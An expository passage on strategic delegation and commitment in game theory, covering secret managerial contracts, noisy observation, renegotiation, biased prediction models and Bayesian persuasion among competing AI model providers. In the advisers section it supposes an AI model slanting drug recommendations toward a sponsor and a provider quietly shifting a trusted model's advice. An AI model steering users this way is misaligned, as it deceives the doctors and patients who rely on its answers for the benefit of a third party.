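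Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and manager, and if the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, concede that this result creates "severe difficulties" for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, because outsiders can rarely see firms' contracts.

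Owners who compete on quantity should welcome secrecy because it ends their prisoner's dilemma and raises each owner's profit from 288 to 400. When owners compete on price, secrecy lowers their profits, from 252 to 242 in the price example.

Katz thought his two conditions would typically fail. An owner may then put a term in the contract purely to motivate or insure her manager, and it may commit him against rivals as a side effect. Suppose manager 1 must work hard to find customers, his owner cannot observe his effort, and he will make that effort only if he gets a bonus of 6 per unit sold. Firm 2 cannot see the bonus but knows why the owner needs it. Firm 1 then makes 24 units, firm 2 makes 18, and owner 1 earns 432 before counting the value of the effort. She could raise this to 441 by secretly cancelling the bonus, but she would lose the effort. Firm 2 can therefore count on the bonus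 if the effort is worth more than 9.

Rivals may also find out about a contract by accident, or because the law makes firms disclose executive pay. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which delegation helps even though the rival does not observe it and the players could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on the probability that the rival will observe the delegation, whether the players may meet again, and whether the agent receives an incentive scheme or direct instructions.

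To see the effect of the first factor, suppose that only owner 1 can distort and manager 2 sees her contract with some probability. Both managers know whether he has seen it. If he has not, he has to guess its terms, and in equilibrium he guesses correctly.

| Chance that the rival sees the contract | Reduction in perceived cost | Owner 1's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 409 |
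| 25% | 3.4 | 420 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 436 |
| 100% | 15 | 450 |

If the rival has an even chance of seeing the contract, the owner gains 36, compared with 50 when the contract is fully public. A small distortion costs her little when the rival doesn't see it, so she can afford one even if he probably won't look. Katz's result therefore describes an extreme case, and a commitment loses its value gradually as the rival becomes less likely to see it.

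Biased beliefs are harder to inspect than contracts, but rivals can sometimes infer them. Heller and Winter suggest habits and traits that both create a bias and reveal it to others, such as consulting biased experts, passionately following an ideology, or having a narcissistic personality.

### Threats that nobody tests

Koçkesen and Ok found that secret contracts can have a much greater effect when the players move one after the other. In their example, a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. She would accept even the low offer, so he makes that one.

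If the responder hires an agent to answer for her, the proposer can see that he faces an agent but does not know the contract. A tough contract pays the agent only if he rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. If the proposer expects the tough contract, he makes the high offer and the agent accepts it. The responder then has no reason to switch secretly to the weak contract, because the agent would accept the high offer under either contract.

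The tough contract costs nothing to keep because its agent, like Schelling's, never has to carry out his threat, whereas a sales bonus is costly to keep because the manager acts on it.

There is also an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody. If the proposer thinks that any agent he meets has at least a one-in-five chance of holding the weak contract, he makes the low offer, so hiring an agent is not worth the money. Koçkesen and Ok find this belief unreasonable, since no responder would pay an agent to accept an offer that she could accept herself. They rule out such beliefs with a stricter definition of equilibrium. Under that definition, a player always hires an agent if two conditions hold. Hiring must be cheap enough, and she must get more than she gets on her own in some Nash equilibrium where the other side's choices are always sensible given what it expects. In the example,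 the agent's pay and the cost of the contract must total less than $4.

When two firms choose output in turn, this means the leader does not delegate but the follower almost always does. In the running example, the follower's threat to make 20 units if the leader makes 20, and 30 otherwise, was empty. But the follower's owner can hire a manager and pay him only if he follows exactly this plan. The leader then makes 20 units, and the follower's owner earns 400 instead of 225, before paying the manager.

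The follower's owner would earn more with a harsher plan. If her manager makes 29 units when the leader makes 2, and 60 units otherwise, the leader does best to make 2 units and earn 58, while she earns 841. The theory therefore predicts that the follower will gain from delegation, but gives little indication of how much.

The result holds only if the rival knows that he is facing an agent, and the owner and agent know the same facts. It also assumes that they cannot change the contract once play begins and that only one side can hire an agent.

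### Seeing the move imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the leader's move removes the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, worked through Bagwell's example, in which each player chooses S (Stackelberg) or C (Cournot). The table gives the leader's payoff first.

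| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader's move. If she sees it perfectly, the leader earns 5 from S and 4 from C, so he chooses S. If they move at the same time, C is better for him whatever she does, so he chooses C and earns 4.

Suppose instead that the follower receives a signal of the leader's move that is right 99 per cent of the time. If she is certain that he has chosen S, she will treat a C signal as an error and choose S anyway, so he can switch to C and earn 6. Choosing S with certainty is therefore not an equilibrium, but choosing C with certainty is, because she will dismiss an S signal in the same way.

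In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

1. The leader chooses S with a probability of 99 per cent and C otherwise.
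2. A C signal is now equally likely to be an error or the truth, so the follower is indifferent between her two choices when she receives one.
3. She chooses S after every S signal, and with a probability of 24/49 after a C signal.
4. This makes the leader indifferent too, and he earns about 4.99 on average.

The leader still earns about 4.88 in this kind of equilibrium when the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, and 4.5 when it is right 75 per cent of the time. Turocy shows that the equilibrium disappears below 75 per cent. He also finds a third equilibrium at 99 per cent accuracy, in which the leader rarely chooses S. The mixed strategies show that commitment can survive noise, but not that it always does. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a similar conclusion for games with more players. In almost all such games,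 at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise survives approximately when the noise is small, but it may not be the outcome the leader wants.

The mixed equilibrium is demanding because the leader must occasionally choose C only to keep the signal informative. Even so, commitment worked better in the laboratory than Bagwell's argument suggests. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a similar game, each with a different signal quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support his prediction.

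Like noise, having to pay to observe the leader's move can undermine commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games even a small fee leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. In the quantity example, a follower who is certain that the leader will make 30 units can save the fee and make 15. But if the follower makes 15 without looking, the leader would rather make 22.5, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. The result also covers price competition between differentiated products and the indirect commitments in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. It depends on full rationality, however, and the leader's advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes.

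The advantage can also return if the follower has something to learn. In a 2014 working paper, the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer argues that commitment keeps its value whenever the follower gains from information about the leader's move, which is usually true in practice. Suppose the leader's unit cost is 30 or 50 with equal probability, and the follower does not know which. A leader that expects the follower to observe its output makes 40 units when its cost is low and 20 when it is high, and observing raises the follower's average profit by 25. A leader that expects to go unobserved makes 25 or 15 units, and observing would still raise the follower's average profit by 6.25. If observing costs less than 6.25, the follower always does it and the leader keeps its advantage.

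This seems to describe most markets better than Bagwell's example does, because firms seldom know each other's costs exactly. Rivals find it easiest to stop checking a plan that never changes.

### Contracts that can be renegotiated

A rival who has read a contract still can't be sure it is in force. If firm 1 publishes a contract with a perceived cost of 25, secretly cancelling it raises the firm's profit by about 56, however much firm 2 produces. If owner 1 and her manager can cancel it freely, firm 2 should ignore the contract and produce 20 units.

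Renegotiation also defeats the untested threat. If the proposer in the bargaining example makes the low offer despite the tough contract, the responder would rather rewrite the contract and let her agent accept $1 than get nothing. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that delegation has no commitment power in their model if owner and agent know the same facts and can renegotiate at any point without cost. But if rewriting the contract costs at least $1, the responder gains nothing by giving in, and the threat holds.

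In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied agents who know something about themselves that their principals do not. The principals announce contracts publicly but can renegotiate them in secret, both at the outset and later, before the agents play. According to Koçkesen and Ok, the paper found that public contracts may still commit the parties if one side knew more than the other when they signed.

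The private information matters because an agent has to agree to give up his old contract, and the principal may not know what price he would accept. A simpler case than the one Caillaud and colleagues studied shows the effect. Suppose firm 1's manager would lose prestige if the firm cut its output, and he values that loss at either 10 or 50, with equal probability. Only he knows which. Both figures are below 56, so an owner who knew his price would always buy him out. An owner who doesn't know it, and can make only one offer, has two sensible choices.

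- She can offer 50, which he will always accept, and gain 6.
- She can offer 10, which he will accept half the time, and gain 46 when he does, or 23 on average.

Owner 1 therefore offers 10, and the published contract stays in force half the time. Firm 2 anticipates this and makes 17.5 units instead of 20. Owner 1 earns 418 on average after paying for the cancellations, compared with 400 if she had never published a biased contract.

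The manager has to know his own price from the start. If he and the owner could renegotiate before he learned it, she could offer him the average of 30, cancel the contract every time and gain 26. Firm 2 would expect this and go back to making 20 units. The owner benefits overall from not knowing his price, because this keeps her from reaching a deal that would have ruined the commitment.

### Commitment within limits

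Many firms can restrict their later choices without fixing them exactly. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, give the example of a company with a temporary monopoly on a new drug, whose early investments partly determine its later decisions. In their model, a leader first publicly picks one of several sets of actions. Both players then choose their actions at the same time, and the leader must choose from that set.

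In the quantity example, suppose firm 1 can commit only to a range of output, either less than 25 units or at least 25. If it chooses the lower range, both firms make 20 units and it earns 400. If it chooses the upper range, it makes exactly 25, because it would prefer to make less once firm 2 has cut back but cannot. Firm 2 makes 17.5 and firm 1 earns 437.5. A coarse commitment therefore gives firm 1 most of the Stackelberg leader's gain.

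| Dividing line between the two ranges | Firm 1's choice | Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | At least 25 | 25 | 437.5 |
| 30 | At least 30 | 30 | 450 |
| 38 | At least 38 | 38 | 418 |
| 45 | Less than 45 | 20 | 400 |

Bizzotto and colleagues prove that when the available sets divide the leader's options into unbroken ranges, the leader's payoff lies between the Cournot and Stackelberg levels. If there are several Cournot outcomes, the lower bound is the worst of them. But a leader that could only promise not to exceed some maximum output would gain nothing, because its rival cuts output only when the leader is forced to produce more.

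A leader can do worse than in Cournot's model when the sets have gaps. In one example, unit costs fall as output rises, and each firm cuts its output by five-sixths of a unit when the other adds one. The leader earns about 0.124 at the Cournot output of 5/11. It must choose between a middle range, from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, and a set that contains everything else. The second set includes the Cournot output, but it also allows an equilibrium in which the leader produces only 1/8 and earns about 0.024. If both firms expect that equilibrium, the leader prefers the middle range, where it produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081.

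The trap requires firms to react strongly to each other. It cannot occur in the quantity example, where each firm adjusts its output by only half a unit when its rival's output changes by one unit.

The same analysis applies when a leader fixes its output exactly but the follower learns only which range it falls in. Suppose a regulator announces only whether firm 1 has made at least 39 units. Firm 1 will then make exactly 39 and earn 409.5, because firm 2 would take any smaller output to be the Cournot output of 20. Firm 2 makes 10.5 and the price is 50.5. If the regulator published the exact figure, the price would be 55, and if it published nothing, 60. Bizzotto and colleagues find that a report with only two possible messages can do better than either full disclosure or none, whether the aim is to help consumers, firms or both together.

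### Contracts that respond to the rival

So far, harder evidence and firmer contracts have made commitments more believable. But if owners can commit to any contract, the theory no longer makes a definite prediction. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that public contracts can support cooperation between players who would otherwise compete.

In the quantity example, suppose each owner publishes a contract that pays her manager only in two cases:

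- he makes 15 units and the rival makes 15; or
- he makes 60 units and the rival makes any other amount.

If both managers expect 15 units from each other, both make 15, and each firm earns 450, its share of the cartel profit. Neither owner can gain by changing her contract. If owner 2 told manager 2 to maximize profit, manager 1 would prepare to make 60 units, and manager 2 could do no better than make nothing. If she told manager 2 to make 22.5 units, the price would fall below cost. The owners have formed a cartel without an agreement or repeated competition, because each contract contains the punishment that would normally come in the next period.

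Contracts of the same form can support any pair of outputs that earns both firms a profit, even if the outputs are unequal. The essay *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes such findings as partial folk theorems for games that delegates play only once. A folk theorem is a result that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. Folk theorems usually concern repeated games, where players can punish each other in later rounds.

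Many outcomes can remain possible even when contracts are secret. In follow-up work that Koçkesen and Ok summarise, Koçkesen studied games in which players move in turn and both hire agents under secret contracts. The players can reach any Nash equilibrium payoffs that give each more than the minimum it can guarantee itself. Heller and Winter rule out biased beliefs that mistake an increase for a decrease, and require that a player not change his behaviour when he notices no change in his rival's. Dropping either requirement also makes the set of possible outcomes very large in many games.

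The price of 52 in Fershtman and Judd's model therefore depends on owners rewarding profit and sales in fixed proportions. Pay based on market share led to a price of 53.6, pay based on relative profit led to 55, and contracts that threaten to flood the market can lead to almost any price. Simple contracts are the more realistic assumption for most firms. A board would find it hard to defend paying a manager to make 60 units at a ruinous price, and competition authorities would notice a contract that rewards him for limiting output when a rival does.

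Owners could also hand their decisions to a shared intermediary, such as a cartel or an online platform. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask when a game still has only one possible outcome if players can delegate this way. The answer depends on what the intermediary can do to a player who leaves. If it can only carry on with its plan for the others, there are some markets where it cannot change the outcome. Earlier results they cite imply that these include quantity competition with linear demand and rising marginal cost.

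An intermediary that can direct everyone else to punish a player who leaves has much more power. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that a game with such an intermediary has a single outcome only if, after suitable rescaling of the payoffs, that outcome alone gives the highest total payoff and each player can secure its share without the others' cooperation. The quantity example fails this test because either firm could flood the market, so neither can guarantee itself more than zero. The intermediary could therefore hold both to the cartel output of 15 units.

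## Commitments aimed at customers, entrants and people who rely on advice

A firm can also use a commitment to influence parties other than its existing rivals. A large buyer may bind itself so that its suppliers charge less, and a seller may distort its product to keep a newcomer out. Similarly, advisers can fix in advance how they will answer the people who consult them.

### Buyers who always take the lowest price

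Suppose a defence ministry needs two aircraft this year and a third next year. The third is worth 6 to it. Two manufacturers can each build only two aircraft over the two years, at no cost. If the ministry buys both of this year's aircraft from one manufacturer, the other will be the only seller next year and will charge 6. If it buys one from each, both will be able to build one more, and competition for the last order will push the price down to zero.

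A ministry that looks ahead will therefore split this year's order unless one manufacturer is cheaper by more than 6. The manufacturers know this, so each can charge up to 6 more than the other and still sell an aircraft. Biglaiser and Vettas (2005) found in *Dynamic price competition with capacity constraints and strategic buyers* that no pair of fixed prices is stable in such a market. The manufacturers instead set their prices at random, and each expects to earn more than 6, so the ministry pays more than 12 on average.

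Suppose the ministry hires a purchasing agent and orders him always to buy from the cheapest seller. A manufacturer that loses this year's order will earn 6 next year as the only seller, so each will cut its price to 3 per aircraft to win the order, but no further. The ministry pays 6 this year and 6 next year, or 12 in total. The agent's rule is a biased position because at these prices the ministry could split the order and pay only 6 in total. But if the manufacturers expected a split order, they would not offer these prices.

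Anton, Biglaiser and Vettas report in *Dynamic price competition with capacity constraints and a strategic buyer* (2014) that a buyer benefits from either using such an agent or committing not to buy again later. The 2005 paper notes that many governments give their purchasing officers no discretion. These rules also make bribery harder, so their existence is weak evidence that governments adopt them to influence prices.

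The result depends on how the manufacturers price. Biglaiser and Vettas find that if the manufacturers can quote a separate price for each aircraft, they earn no extra profit, and the buyer gains nothing by promising not to return. If there are two buyers, both would like to spread their orders evenly to keep the sellers competing, but they cannot coordinate, so there is a 50 per cent chance that one seller sells everything it can make while half of the other's capacity stays idle.

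### A worse product that keeps a challenger out

*Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) studies firms that sell predictions, such as credit scores or election forecasts. The bias is in the product, whereas the biased algorithms discussed earlier guided a firm's own prices. An incumbent may choose more bias than its customer would want, and the commitment is aimed at a firm that has not yet entered the market.

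The paper's Gaussian example shows what bias means here. A customer wants to predict an unknown quantity that is 0 on average and has a variance of, say, 100. Each firm has one reading of it, with noise that also has a variance of 100 and is independent across firms. A model multiplies the reading by a number r between 0 and 1.

- The bias is the average gap between the prediction and the truth. A multiplier below 1 pulls predictions towards zero, so the gap is (1 − r) times the true value, and it adds (1 − r)² × 100 to the expected squared error.
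- The variance measures how much the prediction would change with a different reading. It adds r² × 100.

A multiplier of 1 has no bias but passes on all the noise, for an error of 100. The best single model has a multiplier of 0.5 and an error of 50. A customer without a model would guess 0 and have an error of 100, so if each unit of error costs her 1, a monopolist can charge her 50 for the best model.

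The entry game has four steps.

1. The incumbent chooses its model, and the challenger sees which one.
2. The challenger decides whether to pay the cost of entry and, if so, chooses its own model.
3. The firms in the market set their prices.
4. The customer buys one or both models and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

If both firms are in the market, each can charge only for the error its model removes for a customer who already has the other model. Averaging two predictions removes some of the noise, because the readings are independent, but it reduces the bias little if both models shrink their predictions towards zero. The challenger's model is therefore worth more to a customer whose first model is noisy than to one whose first model is biased.

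Suppose that no available technique allows a multiplier above 0.6. The challenger will then always choose 0.6 in the cases below.

| Incumbent's multiplier | Error from bias | Error from variance | Total error | Price the challenger could charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 14.5 |
| 0.45 | 30.25 | 20.25 | 50.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 14.0 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 9 | 58 | 16.7 |

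Multipliers of 0.6 and 0.4 give the customer equally accurate predictions, but the challenger can charge 18 against the first and only 14 against the second. If entry costs 14, the challenger will enter against the best model, because it can charge 14.5, but will stay out if the incumbent chooses a multiplier of 0.45. That choice lowers the incumbent's monopoly price by only 0.5, to 49.5, whereas it could charge at most 18 if it shared the market.

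The general proof uses the same reasoning as the earlier examples of small distortions. Dasaratha and colleagues start from the most accurate model and replace a little variance with bias. At first this leaves the total error unchanged, but it reduces what any challenger could add. This keeps the challenger out for some range of entry costs, which in the example is narrow, from about 13.8 to 14.5. At lower costs no amount of bias deters entry, and at higher costs the incumbent has no need to distort. Too much bias also backfires, because a customer with a bad first model will pay more for a second.

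The incumbent must be unable to change its model later. If the challenger entered against a multiplier of 0.45, the incumbent would want to switch to 0.6, and the challenger could then charge 18. A challenger that expects this will enter. The choice might be credible if it is built into the model through months of expensive training, but not if it is a setting that an engineer can change in an afternoon.

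The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that every available model is biased in the same direction. If the challenger could sell an unbiased model, with a multiplier of 1, it could charge 16.7 against the incumbent's best model and more against any other, so the incumbent's distortion would only help the challenger. The second is that the customer can average predictions but not correct them. In this example, a customer who knew the multiplier was 0.45 could divide the prediction by 0.45 to recover the original reading. Dasaratha and colleagues rule this out because it is more sophisticated than the behaviour they want to describe. That seems reasonable for a complicated model whose bias is hard to measure, but not for one as simple as this.

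The incumbent may instead spend too much on accuracy. Suppose both models are unbiased and have a variance of 40, so the challenger could charge 20. If the incumbent buys enough data to cut its variance to 30, the challenger could charge only 12.9. The incumbent may do this even if the data costs more than the improvement is worth to the customer. People in the AI industry call this building a data moat.

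Neither distortion has to occur when the firms choose their models simultaneously. Dasaratha and colleagues show that if each extra model is worth less to the customer than the one before, the efficient choice of models is always an equilibrium, though there may also be inefficient equilibria.

### Advisers who commit to a way of answering

Unlike the firms in *Markets for Models*, an adviser often cares what the customer does with a prediction. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs. Drug A suits 40 per cent of her patients and drug B suits the other 60 per cent. She cannot tell which patient needs which, but an AI model can. The doctor gets 1 point for each patient who receives the right drug. The model's provider, sponsored by the maker of drug A, also gets 1 point for each correct treatment, plus 2 points whenever she prescribes A.

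If the model always recommends the right drug, the provider earns an average of 1.8 points per patient. It can raise this to 2.2 with a slanted rule that recommends A for everyone who needs it and for two-thirds of those who need B. The doctor then sees A recommended for 80 per cent of her patients. A is right for half of them, so she has no reason to ignore the recommendation. Under this rule, 60 per cent of patients get the right drug, the same share as if the doctor prescribed B to everyone without the model.

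This is an example of Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender publicly commits to a rule for turning what it learns into messages, and a receiver who knows the rule draws the right conclusions and does what is best for her. The slanted rule is a strategic distortion, and the doctor is the counterparty.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend this theory to conversations with several AI models. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model continues any conversation. The user learns the rules, decides how to question the models and then acts. The paper's main condition is that the user's payoff is approximately equal to

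w₁ × provider 1's payoff + w₂ × provider 2's payoff + … + a constant,

where none of the weights is negative. In mathematical terms, her payoff lies in the non-negative span of the providers' payoffs, up to a constant. No single provider has to share her aims, but their biases have to cancel out for some choice of weights.

Suppose the maker of drug B sponsors a second provider, which gets 1 point for each correct treatment and 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes B. The doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the average of the providers' payoffs is her payoff plus 1, and the condition holds exactly.

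Let x be the share of patients who get the right drug and s the share who get drug A. Provider A earns x + 2s and provider B earns x + 2(1 − s), for a total of 2x + 2. Either provider could reveal the truth on its own, in which case provider A would earn 1.8 and provider B 2.2. In equilibrium neither can gain by doing so, so provider A must already earn at least 1.8 and provider B at least 2.2. Their total must therefore be at least 4, which is possible only if every patient gets the right drug. Provider A's slanted rule, for instance, would leave provider B with 1 point per patient, so provider B would reveal the truth.

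The biases can differ in strength. If provider B got 6 points for each prescription instead of 2, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would make the biases cancel. But both providers have to care at least a little about correct treatment, because if they cared only about sales, no weights would reproduce the doctor's payoff.

Now suppose both providers favour drug A, with bonuses of 2 and 3 points. The condition fails because no non-negative weights can cancel two bonuses for the same drug. If both adopt the slanted rule, they earn 2.2 and 3 points per patient. Neither wants to be more honest, because the doctor would then prescribe less of A. The doctor gains nothing from having the second provider.

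In the general theorem, if the weighted sum is always within some error of the user's payoff, she gets within twice that error of what a perfectly aligned provider could give her. Collina and colleagues prove this for a user who consults every model, if her actions don't depend on which provider switches to the aligned rule. This condition holds if any provider can tell her everything it knows. They also prove the result without this condition for a user who tries all the models and then chooses one.

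They tested whether such weights exist by giving a language model 100 reworded versions of a prompt and treating each version as a provider. On 1,000 moral scenarios, where the target was the model's answers to the original prompt, the best weighted average of the 100 had about 52 per cent less error than the best single version. On film ratings, where the target was real people's average ratings, it had about 71 per cent less. A simple average did worse on films than the best single version. These results support the idea that a weighted average of many imperfect models can come close to a user's aims. However, the reworded prompts were all attempts to capture those aims, so no common motive biased them. Commercial providers may share a motive, such as profiting from longer conversations, and adding more providers with the same motive will not cancel the bias.

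As Collina and colleagues recount, Gentzkow and Kamenica had already shown in *Competition in Persuasion* (2016) that when several senders compete and each can disclose everything, full disclosure is an equilibrium. If two senders reveal the truth, neither can hide it by changing its own rule. This holds whatever the senders want, so even the two providers that favour drug A have an honest equilibrium. But they also have a slanted one, in which both earn more. The span condition gives a stronger guarantee because it rules out every equilibrium in which the user does badly.

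Other work reached similar guarantees under different conditions. Ravindran and Cui (2020) found that senders with exactly opposed interests reveal everything in all equilibria, but under a condition that fails if there are more states of the world than actions. Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) required some chance that each sender was perfectly aligned with the receiver. Providers that meet the span condition, by contrast, can all have known biases and share some interests.

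### Many users and one public model

A provider usually serves many users who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask when competition serves all of these users. Their Weak Market Alignment condition requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action, and each user's payoff to be a non-negative combination of the terms that concern her. Both requirements may hold approximately.

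If providers can commit to a different rule for each user, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. This is not guaranteed if each provider has to use one rule for everyone.

A version of the paper's example shows why. Two users face a question with ten equally likely answers. Each gets 1 point for the right answer and 0.2 points for declining, so a user who knows nothing will decline. Both providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 1 point if user 1 answers correctly and 2 points if user 2 declines. Provider 2 has the reverse preferences.

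| | Payoff of each user | Points for each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone, both providers silent | 0.2 | 2 |
| Separate rules, each provider informs the user it wants to inform | 1 | 1 |

With a single rule, a provider that revealed the answer would inform both users and drop from 2 points to 1, so both providers stay silent. With separate rules, provider 1 can inform only user 1, and provider 2 can inform only user 2. Each gains a point from its own disclosure but loses 2 from the other's. The providers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the users benefit. Collina and colleagues compare this to a result by Thisse and Vives (1988), in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete their profits away.

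A stronger condition, Strong Market Alignment, restores the guarantee for public models. Each provider's payoff must be a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs, and each user's payoff must have positive weight for at least one provider. If the providers can also reveal everything they know, every user does well. But adding one user can remove this guarantee. In the paper's example, a single provider tells its only user the truth, which gives her a payoff of 1. A second user then arrives, and the provider strongly prefers that this user decline to act. It stops informing either user, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised rules, newcomers do not weaken the guarantee for existing users.

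### If the adviser cannot commit

All these results assume that a provider fixes its rule before it sees the case. In cheap talk, by contrast, an adviser sees the case first and then says whatever suits it, without penalty. In the drug example, provider A gets 2 points if a patient who needs B receives A, but only 1 if the patient receives B, so it prefers A for every patient, just as provider B prefers B. Each argues for its own drug in the same way whatever the patient needs, so the doctor learns nothing from their advice.

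| Providers | Patients treated correctly if rules are fixed in advance | Patients treated correctly under cheap talk |
|---|---|---|
| One, favouring A | 60% | 60% |
| Two, with opposed biases | 100% | 60% |
| Two, both favouring A | 60% or 100%, depending on the equilibrium | 60% or 100%, depending on the equilibrium |

With a single provider, only the provider benefits from commitment. It earns 2.2 points per patient with the slanted rule and 0.6 under cheap talk, when the doctor ignores it and always prescribes B. With two opposed providers, all of the doctor's gain from competition depends on commitment. Two providers that both favour A can both be honest even without commitment if she prescribes A only when both recommend it, because neither can then gain by lying alone. But they may equally well both recommend A for everyone, in which case she will ignore them. If the bonuses were less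 than 1 point, each provider would prefer the right drug for every patient and could tell the truth.

Collina and colleagues justify the assumption by likening commitment to releasing a model with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A released model does differ from a salesman in this respect, because its provider trained it before any particular patient came along. But many providers can still change the instructions they add to a model, or replace the model without much notice. Once the doctor trusts an honest model from provider A and follows all its advice, the provider could make it recommend A to everyone and earn 2.4 points per patient instead of 1.8. She would soon notice that, but a small shift towards A could go undetected for much longer.

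The user also has to know the rule. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, she learns it partly from how a model has answered other people, which works best when everyone gets the same model. A provider makes the strongest commitment by publishing its weights, because users can keep a copy that the provider cannot alter. But if providers publish their models and there are many users, competition may leave everyone uninformed. Personalised models avoid that problem in theory, but a user can then learn much less from other people's experience about the rule that applies to her.

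## How the number of players changes the distortion

The doctor gained from a second adviser when its bias differed from the first one's, so the variety of advisers mattered more than their number. Producers who compete on quantity all have a reason to distort in the same direction, and their number matters a great deal. In a market with more firms, each owner can get more rivals to cut output, but her firm is smaller, so she benefits on fewer sales.

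### The quantity game with n firms

Suppose n firms share the market of the quantity example, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40. Let d = 100 − 40 = 60. As before, the owners simultaneously publish their managers' perceived costs, and then the managers simultaneously choose their outputs.

A manager's best response is to produce

q = price − perceived cost.

If owner 1 gets her manager to make one more unit, each of the other n − 1 managers makes 1/n of a unit less. Total output therefore rises by only 1/n, and the price falls by 1/n. The extra unit earns the firm its margin m, the gap between the price and the true cost, but reduces the price of the q units it already sells by 1/n each. The owner does best where these are equal:

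m = q/n, or q = n × m.

If all n owners follow this rule, total output is n² × m. The margin is also d minus total output, so

m = d/(n² + 1).

Each manager produces m plus whatever his owner has taken off his perceived cost. The cut is therefore q − m, which is

(n − 1)d/(n² + 1).

In Cournot's game without contracts, N firms have a margin of d/(N + 1). So n firms whose owners all distort charge the same price as n² firms whose owners do not. Two distorting firms charge 52, the same price as four ordinary firms, and ten distorting firms charge the same price as a hundred ordinary firms.

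| Number of firms | Cut in perceived cost | Price with distortion | Price without | Profit of each firm with distortion | Profit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 12 | 52 | 60 | 288 | 400 |
| 3 | 12 | 46 | 55 | 108 | 225 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 43.5 | 52 | 49.8 | 144 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 3.5 | 29.8 |

A monopolist has no rival to influence, so she doesn't distort her manager's incentives. The cut in managers' perceived marginal cost is the same with two firms as with three, and it shrinks as the number of firms rises above three.

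From his owner's point of view, a manager paid only on profit overestimates how much extra output lowers the price. He takes the other firms' output as given, so he thinks an extra unit will lower the price by 1, when it will really lower it by 1/n. The cut exactly offsets this error of 1 − 1/n on each of the q units he sells, so it equals (1 − 1/n) × q. With two firms that is half of 24 units, and with three it is two-thirds of 18, both of which are 12. With more firms the cut shrinks, because each firm's output keeps falling while the fraction can't rise above 1. With ten firms it is nine-tenths of 5.9 units, or about 5.3.

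Fershtman and Judd's Theorem 4 shows that owners' instructions approach plain profit maximisation as the number of firms becomes very large. In their contract, the weight on profit is 0.7 with two or three firms, 0.74 with four and 0.87 with ten. The distortion therefore increases from one firm to two, stays the same from two to three, and falls only as further firms enter.

A smaller cut can still take a larger share of the owners' profit. Mutual distortion costs two firms 28 per cent of their Cournot profit and ten firms 88 per cent. Margins in a crowded market are so thin that even a modest sales bonus removes most of them.

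### When only one owner can commit

Now suppose that only one owner can publish a biased contract. Perhaps hers is the only firm that has to disclose its executive pay, or the other firms have no separate managers. The rule q = n × m still applies to her, but each of her n − 1 rivals now makes only m units. Total output is (2n − 1) × m, so the margin is d/(2n) and her cut is

(n − 1)d/(2n).

This grows with n. Her profit is d²/(4n), compared with d²/(n + 1)² if she could not commit.

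| Number of firms | Cut in perceived cost | Price | Profit of the firm that commits | Its profit without commitment | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 400 | 225 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 300 | 225 | 100 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 225 | 144 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 27 | 43 | 90 | 29.8 | 9 |

The owner's manager makes 30 units, the monopoly output, however many rivals the firm has. More rivals reduce the owner's profit on each unit but do not make her instruction any milder. Commitment adds the most to her profit, 81, when there are four firms, and about 60 when there are ten. The gain keeps rising relative to what she would earn without commitment, and with ten firms commitment triples her profit.

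Other owners who can also commit to a biased position are therefore the main restraint on an owner. This is clearest in a market with ten firms when the number of owners who can commit varies.

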